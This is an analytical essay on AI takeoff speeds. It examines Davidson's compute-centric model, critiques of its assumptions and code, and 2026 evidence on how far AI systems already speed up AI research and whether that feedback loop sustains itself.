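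Cotra's horizon length could make the gap larger still. Suppose developers can automate 20% of tasks by training on data points that each cover ten seconds of experience, but the hardest tasks need data points that each cover a month. With a model of the same size, human-level AI would need about 260,000 times as much compute as automating the first 20% of tasks.

Evidence from brains suggests a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this to about 120 points for a brain ten times larger, though he calls the extrapolation heroic. That seems enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Training a model ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute if the training data grow in proportion, which implies a gap of two orders of magnitude. The gap is only one order of magnitude if the amount of experience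 stays fixed, as in a human lifetime.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives a simpler version of this argument. People of low intelligence can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and their brain computation differs from that of very intelligent people by less than a factor of ten. The post also gives a reason to doubt the comparison, since AI could already write better essays than many of these people but still couldn't do their jobs.

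Another reason to expect a small gap is that automating only part of a job is difficult in practice. Firms often have to redesign a job before a machine can take over any of it. AI that can do 20% of tasks without much redesign may therefore have to be nearly good enough to do whole jobs.

The main problem with the brain comparisons is that they treat intelligence as a single scale. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's draft argues that these comparisons give only a lower bound on the gap, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. The reviewer therefore recommends using the largest of the lower bounds, whereas Davidson in effect averages them with other estimates. The largest comes from comparing different kinds of task. Language benchmarks already differ by four orders of magnitude, and reinforcement learning has needed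 about four orders of magnitude more than language modelling for networks of similar size. If the economy includes tasks at both extremes, the gap could be more than eight orders of magnitude.

The reviewer also objects to evidence from single skills, such as the amount of compute needed to take a Go program from beginner to champion, because most of that range has no economic value. Only the best Go players can make a living from the game. The same objection weakens an argument for a slow takeoff, that AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and checkers.

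I find the reviewer's point about lower bounds convincing. It suggests that a gap of four orders of magnitude is too small if the training requirement is 10³⁶. If the requirement were much lower, the gap could not be as large as eight orders of magnitude, however much tasks differ.

### What makes effective compute grow

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, split the growth of the previous decade into three parts and forecast how each will change during takeoff. The figures are in orders of magnitude per year.

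| Source of growth | Previous decade | While crossing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on compute | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| More FLOP per dollar | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

He expects spending to grow more slowly because budgets and chip supply are limited, and the other two to grow faster because AI will help with research. At 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, his median gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude would take a little under three years to cross. His fast case is a gap of one order of magnitude crossed at two a year, which takes half a year. His slow case is a gap of eight crossed at 0.5 a year, which takes 16 years.

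To see what the training requirement does by itself, it helps to leave out AI's contribution to research. Davidson makes this calculation for the period after investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he expects when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. He makes four assumptions about growth from then on:

- World spending on AI chips doubles every three years. He bases this on the recent growth of the semiconductor industry, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime.
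- FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first. In the past, each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. That total responds slowly when annual budgets rise, so progress speeds up only gradually.
- Algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.2 years. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings only about 1.25 doublings, but the spending grows faster.
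- The share of the world's AI chips that the largest training run uses roughly doubles every year, until it reaches a limit. Davidson describes this as tripling, but he also gives a growth rate of 72%, which is a doubling with continuous compounding and fits his totals better.

Together, these increase effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and about 0.4 afterwards.

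### Why a low requirement makes takeoff faster

A low training requirement limits the size of the gap. If human-level AI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap is at most three orders of magnitude, and it is smaller if AI hasn't yet reached the 20% mark.

A low requirement also means that developers start crossing the gap while most of the world's AI chips are still being used for other things. When Davidson wrote, he estimated that the largest training run could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 just by using a larger share of the world's computing capacity. He expected this factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030, as training runs took up more of that capacity. The unused capacity is a compute overhang. Moving existing chips into one training run takes money and organisation, but it doesn't require new factories. If the requirement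 is high, developers will have used up most of this overhang before they reach the 20% mark, and must then wait for new chips and better algorithms.

The size of the overhang makes a large difference at Davidson's growth rates. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and the share of chips can rise tenfold, that rise takes about 3.3 years, during which effective compute grows by 2.3 orders of magnitude. Growth then slows, and the remaining 1.7 orders of magnitude take more than four years. The total is 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. A gap of two orders of magnitude closes during the fast period, in less than three years.

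| Gap (orders of magnitude) | How much the share of chips can rise | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not at all | 10 |
| 4 | Tenfold | 7.5 |
| 4 | A hundredfold | 5.7 |
| 2 | Not at all | 5 |
| 2 | Tenfold or more | 2.9 |

Halving the gap from four to two therefore cuts the time by more than half if the share can rise tenfold. If a high requirement also means that the share can't rise, the gap of four takes 10 years and the gap of two takes 2.9 years.

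Developers have already been using up the overhang. At the growth rates that Epoch AI reports for training runs and total computing capacity, the largest run's share of that capacity almost doubles each year, which is about the pace Davidson expected only after investors recognized AI's economic potential. The overhang would also be harder to use than the calculation implies, because AI would already be very profitable at the 20% mark and developers who moved their chips to training would turn away many paying customers.

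A low requirement can also slow takeoff, because a small training run implies less hardware for running AI afterward. Davidson's milestones require enough hardware to run AI in place of everyone who now does a task. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and AI that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, he calculates that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time developers had trained human-level AI. If the requirement were instead 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and training took about four months, the training hardware could run only 3 million copies. That is far too few to replace the world's workers, even if there were ten times as many chips elsewhere.

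This assumes that each copy still needs as much compute as before. If the training requirement is low because a much smaller network is enough, each copy also needs less compute to run. Under the compute-optimal rule, the compute needed to run a model grows as the square root of its training compute, so the same hardware could run about 5 billion copies. A shortage of copies would therefore slow takeoff mainly if the network has to be as large as a brain but learns from little data.

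If the training requirement is high, developers will have plenty of hardware for running AI, which they could use to make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer considers this trade-off so likely that the takeoff model should include it by default. Including it would reduce the difference in takeoff speed between high and low requirements.

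### Davidson's probabilities

With Davidson's best guesses, the simple calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. His computer simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds bottlenecks, which raise the estimate to about 12 years. It then adds AI's contribution to research and economic growth, which lowers the estimate to about five years.

In a Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range between a value that makes takeoff slow and one that makes it fast. He linked some inputs so that high training requirements tended to go with large gaps. When a run's inputs implied that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, he redrew inputs other than the training requirement. Redrawing them ruled out large gaps in runs with low requirements and reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3.

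The table gives the length of takeoff in years, from the 20% mark to full automation, assuming that full automation happens before 2100. For example, there is a 10% chance that takeoff is at least as fast as the 10th percentile figure.

| Percentile | Model, median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Model, median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
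| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Lowering the median training requirement 100,000-fold shortens the median takeoff by a little over a year and slow takeoffs, at the 90th percentile, by more than six years. It also moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to about 2034. Davidson found that takeoff speed depended most on the training requirement and second most on the gap.

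His own distribution is wider than the model's. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly across even a large gap. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general, to allow time to gather data, put AI systems to use and move workers to other tasks.

### What critics found in the model

Davidson argues that a takeoff lasting decades is hard to reconcile with a moderate training requirement. Once AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, investment rises and AI helps with research, so the largest training run grows quickly. If human-level AI were still decades away at that point, it would have to be extremely hard to train.

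A critic who read the model's code found that the result rests partly on an assumption about easy tasks. The user chooses the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap, and the code works out how much effective compute every other level of automation needs. Every level is the full requirement divided by a fixed power of the gap. If new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, and nothing changes at the 20% mark, the user has to raise both inputs a thousandfold. The code then lowers the compute needed for the easiest tasks:

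| Share of tasks that AI can perform | Requirement 10³⁶, gap 10⁴ | Requirement 10³⁹, gap 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Just above 0% | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The 5% mark now needs about 12 times less effective compute, so AI reaches 6% of tasks, and investors start spending much more, about two and a half years earlier. Oddly, raising the training requirement for the hardest tasks has lowered it for the easiest ones. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the levels below 20% fixed, takeoff in the second case lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

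One defense of the original code is that if tasks above the 20% mark span a wide range of difficulty, tasks below it probably do too. This inference is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the tasks, but less so for someone who has just learned that the hardest ones need much more reinforcement learning.

The critic also describes a future with a low requirement and a slow takeoff. Developers automate the easy tasks quickly but lack good data for the rest, so AI's progress disappoints investors and they spend less. Full automation then takes many years, even though the compute it needs is modest. The Full Takeoff Model rarely produces long takeoffs with low requirements, but this is not evidence against such a future, because the model leaves out data and so can't represent it. This seems to be the most serious objection to the claim that a low requirement makes takeoff fast, because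 some kinds of work have much more data available than others.

Another objection is that the model multiplies hardware by software, although the gain from a better algorithm may depend on scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements in which loss fell as compute to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Measuring the advantage of transformers at 10²⁴ FLOP and applying it at 10³⁶ would underestimate it by a factor of about 150. With three such advances, the error would be a factor of several million. High training requirements would then be less of an obstacle than they appear, and the difference in takeoff speed between high and low requirements would shrink.

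Taken together, the reviewer's comments make both fast and slow takeoffs more likely. The reviewer thinks an unexpected improvement in algorithms, which the model can't capture, could well bring human-level AI within a few years. Otherwise, the reviewer expects a slower takeoff than Davidson does, because the gap is probably larger than four.

### Whether it matters that the starting point is 20%

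The length of a takeoff depends on whether you start counting at 10% or 40% automation. To avoid choosing a starting point, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* counts backwards from full automation. The table gives the median number of years each quantity would take to double at its growth rate at the time.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | World output |
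|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In this model, the economy ten years before full automation looks much as it does today. Five years before, it is growing at about 9% a year, faster than the world economy ever has over a sustained period. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years, so takeoff is abrupt whichever starting point one chooses. The figures for world output are probably too high, because the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it is available.

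Christiano's definition doesn't need a starting point either, since it compares successive doublings of world output. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls a takeoff fast if a doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before it, and slow if it takes at least half as long. He expected a couple of doublings to take a third or a quarter as long as the ones before them, and gave more than a 20% chance that at least one doubling would be over eight times faster than the previous one. None of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before it.

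A less obvious problem with the 20% mark is that its list of tasks comes from the 2020 economy. People will invent new kinds of work during takeoff, and AI may be worse at some of it. AI that could do everything people did in 2020 would then fall short of replacing them, and the last part of takeoff would take longer than the model predicts. Davidson suggests raising the training requirement to cover any new tasks, but the user would then have to forecast how the economy will change before running the model, which is meant to help with that forecast.

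### How growth has compared with the forecast

The reviewer also complained that nobody had tested the model against real events, and some of its assumptions can now be tested. The growth mentioned earlier was 10.7x a year instead of the expected 3.6x, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.56. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, so most of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, as it was for Cotra. Davidson noted at the time that a less cautious assumption about algorithms would speed up takeoff.

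At 10.7x a year, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 3.9 years, about half as long as in Davidson's calculation and again without help from AI. If the largest run's share of the world's chips stopped rising, effective compute would still grow 7.8x a year (2.6x from computing capacity and 3x from algorithms), and crossing the gap would take 4.5 years. The compute overhang therefore makes less difference to the crossing time than it did at Davidson's growth rates, and the size of the gap accounts for almost all of the difference.

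In the best-guess version of the model, AI can't readily automate any cognitive tasks until effective compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, that equals 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, nearly three times as much as Grok 4 used. If any developer has passed that level, it did so recently and without disclosing it. Yet AI already matches or beats paid professionals on almost a sixth of the freelance projects mentioned earlier, and it does a large share of the programming at some companies. The model's thresholds for easy tasks therefore look too high. Either the whole requirement is lower than 10³⁶ FLOP, or AI can do the easiest tasks with far less compute than the model's code specifies, as it could if the tasks below the 20% mark were spread over four orders of magnitude instead of two.

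These two explanations imply different things about takeoff. A lower requirement would mean a smaller gap and a faster takeoff. If only the easy tasks need less compute, the remaining distance is as long as Davidson thought, and developers will cross it faster only because effective compute is growing faster.

### What Kokotajlo's inputs change

Kokotajlo entered his own estimate of the training requirement, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, into the model and used a gap of two orders of magnitude instead of four. He also doubled the returns to software research, which he thought fit the historical evidence better. In the resulting simulation, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth followed in mid-2028.

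Without AI's help, closing a gap of two orders of magnitude takes 2.9 years at Davidson's growth rates and just under two years at 10.7x a year. The smaller gap follows largely from the lower requirement. With a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the 20% mark would be at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times GPT-3's training run. At the growth rates that followed, AI would have passed the 20% mark within about two years of GPT-3, and it clearly didn't.

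Kokotajlo's requirement now looks too low as well. If algorithms have improved 3x a year, a training run smaller than Grok 4's should be enough for human-level AI in 2026, but no system has reached that level. His figure could still be right if the algorithms that matter have improved more slowly, but then effective compute has also grown more slowly than 10.7x a year, and takeoff across the same gap would take longer.

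If the 3x rate is roughly right, the requirement is probably between the two estimates. A requirement of 10³³ FLOP would be about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, or nearly 3,000 times Grok 4's training compute. For this requirement, Davidson uses a gap of three orders of magnitude between the 20% mark and human-level AI. If effective compute grew 7.8x to 10.7x a year, developers would cross that gap in about three years, even if AI didn't speed up the research.

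## How AI systems doing AI research shorten takeoff

The crossing times at recent growth rates assume that AI gives researchers no extra help as it improves. In fact, AI systems already do some of the research, which creates a feedback loop:

1. Developers train a model that can take over part of the work of AI research.
2. With its help, they find better algorithms sooner.
3. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the next training run.
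4. The next model is more capable and takes over more of the research.

Hardware has similar feedback loops, because AI can help design chips and the money it earns can buy more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because the software loop is faster. A developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

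### How much partial automation speeds up research

Davidson treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. If AI takes over a share x of them, people can spend all their time on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. On the tasks it has taken over, AI must produce at least as much as people did, since otherwise those tasks would not have been automated. Total output therefore rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x).

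AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, because developers can run more copies than there were people. How much this adds depends on how strongly the unautomated tasks hold up everything else. Davidson expresses the strength of this bottleneck with a parameter ρ. With unlimited AI labour, the increase is:

maximum increase = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

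| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The last tasks matter most. Going from 90% to 95% automation doubles the minimum, just as going from nothing to 50% does.

Davidson calculated these factors for world output and applies the same reasoning to research. The factors describe the immediate effect. The lasting effect is smaller because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. He also assumes that some research needs equipment that AI labour cannot replace. For example, his "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI working with existing equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

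A better model can contribute more to research by needing less compute to run or by being able to do more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these separately. Efficiency gains increase the amount of AI research labour that a given stock of chips provides, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In Davidson's formula, that share sets a maximum on output. Efficiency gains alone can only move output towards the maximum, whereas halving the share raises the maximum eightfold.

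In Davidson's simulations, automation cuts the time needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. A rough calculation gives the same number. If the automated share, x, rises evenly with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and progress speeds up by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x), then each small increase in x takes 1 − x times as long as it would without AI's help. Between 20% and 100%, 1 − x averages 0.4, so the whole period is 40% as long. With the maximum factor, it would be only about 13% as long. The close match with the simulations is partly luck, since they also include diminishing returns and growth in spending.

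Davidson expects software and hardware research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might do 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. For a given training requirement, a larger gap makes takeoff longer but brings human-level AI sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier.

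### When software progress accelerates by itself

Partial automation makes research faster, but it doesn't necessarily make it keep getting faster. To see when it would, suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Let I be all the research effort ever put into software, and let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when I doubles. Then:

- Software efficiency is proportional to I^r.
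- Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research done each year is also proportional to I^r.
- To double I, the AI researchers have to do as much research again as anyone has ever done. This takes a time proportional to I/I^r, or I^(1 − r).

If r is 1, every doubling of research input, I, takes equally long. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and progress gradually slows. So software progress accelerates by itself only if each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency.

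Many writers call this kind of acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research organisation, published two papers on it in 2025. Daniel Eth and Davidson examined whether automating AI research would cause one, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined how fast and how large it would be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Eth and Davidson's paper among studies that find past returns too low for software progress to accelerate without further feedback. Any explosion therefore depends on AI adding to the research workforce.

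The value of 1.25 is Davidson's own estimate from 2023, and Kokotajlo used a figure twice as high. Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values well below 1:

- 0.7 to 2.1
- 0.4 to 2.7
- 1.1 to 3.2

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. Their model is slightly more general and also accounts for how well researchers can work in parallel. In this model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times faster than at the start.

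The same formula gives infinitely many doublings within 19 months, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved in order and chips have a limited speed. Economists have also tested such models mainly on industries whose productivity grows a few percent a year. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the first few doublings than about later ones.

There are several reasons to doubt the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. They measured how much compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI systems doing research depends more directly on how much compute it takes to run one. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew rapidly. If some of the apparent software progress depended on that growth, r would be lower with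 fixed hardware. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them could raise r.

Acceleration could also stop early if AI helps with only some algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, which makes it about 1.8 times more efficient overall. Even unlimited progress on that process could at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short-lived accelerations, or "growth spurts", especially where results are easy to check.

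### Whether experiments need more compute as models grow

AI systems doing research need compute both to come up with ideas and to test them. If they could make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, a much larger AI workforce could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for their turn to run an experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This elasticity measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, compute and labour can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits progress,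 however much there is of the other.

Their two estimates point in opposite directions:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of any kind | 2.58 | More AI researchers can make up for limited compute |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 | More AI researchers bring almost no extra progress without more experiments |

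The first estimate is high because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. At an elasticity of 2.58, doubling wages relative to the price of compute makes companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second estimate is low because the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if they had no good substitute. If this estimate is right, software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware only if better software made new ideas so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

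The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't matter much, but if the ratio changed a lot over the period, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

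This dispute connects the research loop to the training requirement. Suppose a developer can use 10³⁰ FLOP a year for experiments. The number of experiments it can run depends on the size of its largest training run and on how small an experiment can be and still be informative.

| Largest training run (FLOP) | Full-size experiments per year | Experiments per year at a thousandth of full size |
|---|---|---|
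| 10²⁸ | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10³² | One every 100 years | 10 |

If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as full training runs, a higher training requirement means the developer can run fewer experiments once AI can do the research. This weakens the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Better algorithms don't change this as long as the developer keeps its training runs as large as its budget allows, because they improve the experiments and the final run by the same factor. The effect is smaller if the developer's research compute grows along with its training runs.

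Davidson thinks the loop could also be weak if human-level AI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, because developers might have too little hardware to run AI researchers. This is less of a problem at today's hardware scale. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if it had expert-level AI that needed as much compute to run as today's models.

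One reply to the compute objection is that researchers don't need full-size experiments. Scaling laws like those of Kaplan and colleagues already let developers predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and AI might get better at this. If experiments can be ten times smaller and still be informative, a developer can run ten times as many with the same compute. Some algorithmic progress may not need experiments at all.

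The difficulty is that some ideas work much better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, where A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute, and AI's ability is:

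ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they make no difference until developers get more compute. With fixed hardware, even perfect automated research would soon stop producing better models.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that use small runs well, as academic laboratories already do. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress on fixed compute might still be possible, though it would have to come from research that frontier developers have had little reason to do so far.

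AI systems can also run out of ideas before they run out of compute. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. Experiments on such a small model are cheap, so the agents were probably limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of compute. This result comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

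### How the AI Futures Model represents the loop

In December 2025, AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a model of AI timelines and takeoff. In the model, the number of experiments researchers can run depends on coding labour and compute, which only partly substitute for each other. AI first automates coding, which raises the number of experiments until compute limits it. AI then automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so progress can keep accelerating even when the number of experiments can't grow much.

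The model measures progress towards automated coding by time horizons. In the update for early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. Most of this change reflects faster progress in coding, so it is only indirect evidence about how strong the loop will be once coding is automated.

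Forecasters disagree about how much speeding up labour would speed up AI progress when compute stays limited. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated they were about four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and estimates that making labour about five times faster would be enough. It reports that the AI Futures Model puts the required labour speedup at around eight times.

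These figures can be compared by assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed:

| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if labour becomes 4x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40x | 1.3x |
| AI Futures Model | About 8x | 1.6x |
| Redwood Research | About 5x | 1.8x |

On any of these estimates, a large gain in productivity leads to a much smaller gain in the speed of progress. Redwood Research also doubts that the fourfold gain in productivity was real.

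### How strong the loop was in 2026

Most of the evidence about the loop comes from the companies themselves:

| Company | Self-reported figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August |
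| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute that went to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months |
| OpenAI | AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday |

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Used as the x in Davidson's formula, it would imply that research goes 1.35 to 2.5 times faster. But the index counts tasks using Anthropic's own ratings, and AI probably takes over the easiest tasks first. Supervising and checking AI's work also takes time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, as Amdahl's law predicts. Writing eight times as much code therefore doesn't mean that research output grows by the same factor.

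OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

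Surveys of staff are weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Davidson's formula implies such a speed-up.

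Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1:

loop strength = return to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

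The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. The third number, 6.5, means that a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a doubling of algorithmic efficiency at least doubles research effort, which requires each ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive.

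To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If researchers got no productivity gain from the first model and a fourfold gain from the second, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and the strength of the loop would be 0.56. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, so the loop's true strength may be lower.

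The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch AI estimate, covering both pre-training and post-training, of 10x a year. With that figure and research effort still growing 3x a year, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But research effort has probably also grown faster than 3x a year recently, given how much more compute OpenAI uses to run coding agents. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

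The gain per point also seems to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Three of Chan's co-authors are affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic, so they know current research well but also have a stake in how people see it.

METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed is stronger evidence of acceleration than Anthropic's earlier figures. The estimate is still consistent with a loop strength below 1, because a new model can speed up research once without setting off further acceleration. It also doesn't show that AI caused the whole increase.

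Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Naam's evidence of slow progress on real tasks inside OpenAI supports this view, since a strong feedback loop should have sped up that progress.

Overall, the evidence suggests that AI had sped up AI research modestly, but that the feedback loop wasn't yet sustaining itself. Outsiders may not be able to tell when this changes. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

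### What the loop does to the length of takeoff

Even without an explosion, faster software research would shorten takeoff considerably. Suppose human-level AI needs a thousand times the effective compute of AI at the 20% mark. Training compute grows 2.6x a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, and algorithms would improve 3x a year without additional help from AI.

| Speed of software progress | Years to cross a thousandfold gap |
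|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.4 |
| 2x faster | 2.2 |
| 5x faster | 1.1 |
| 10x faster | 0.6 |

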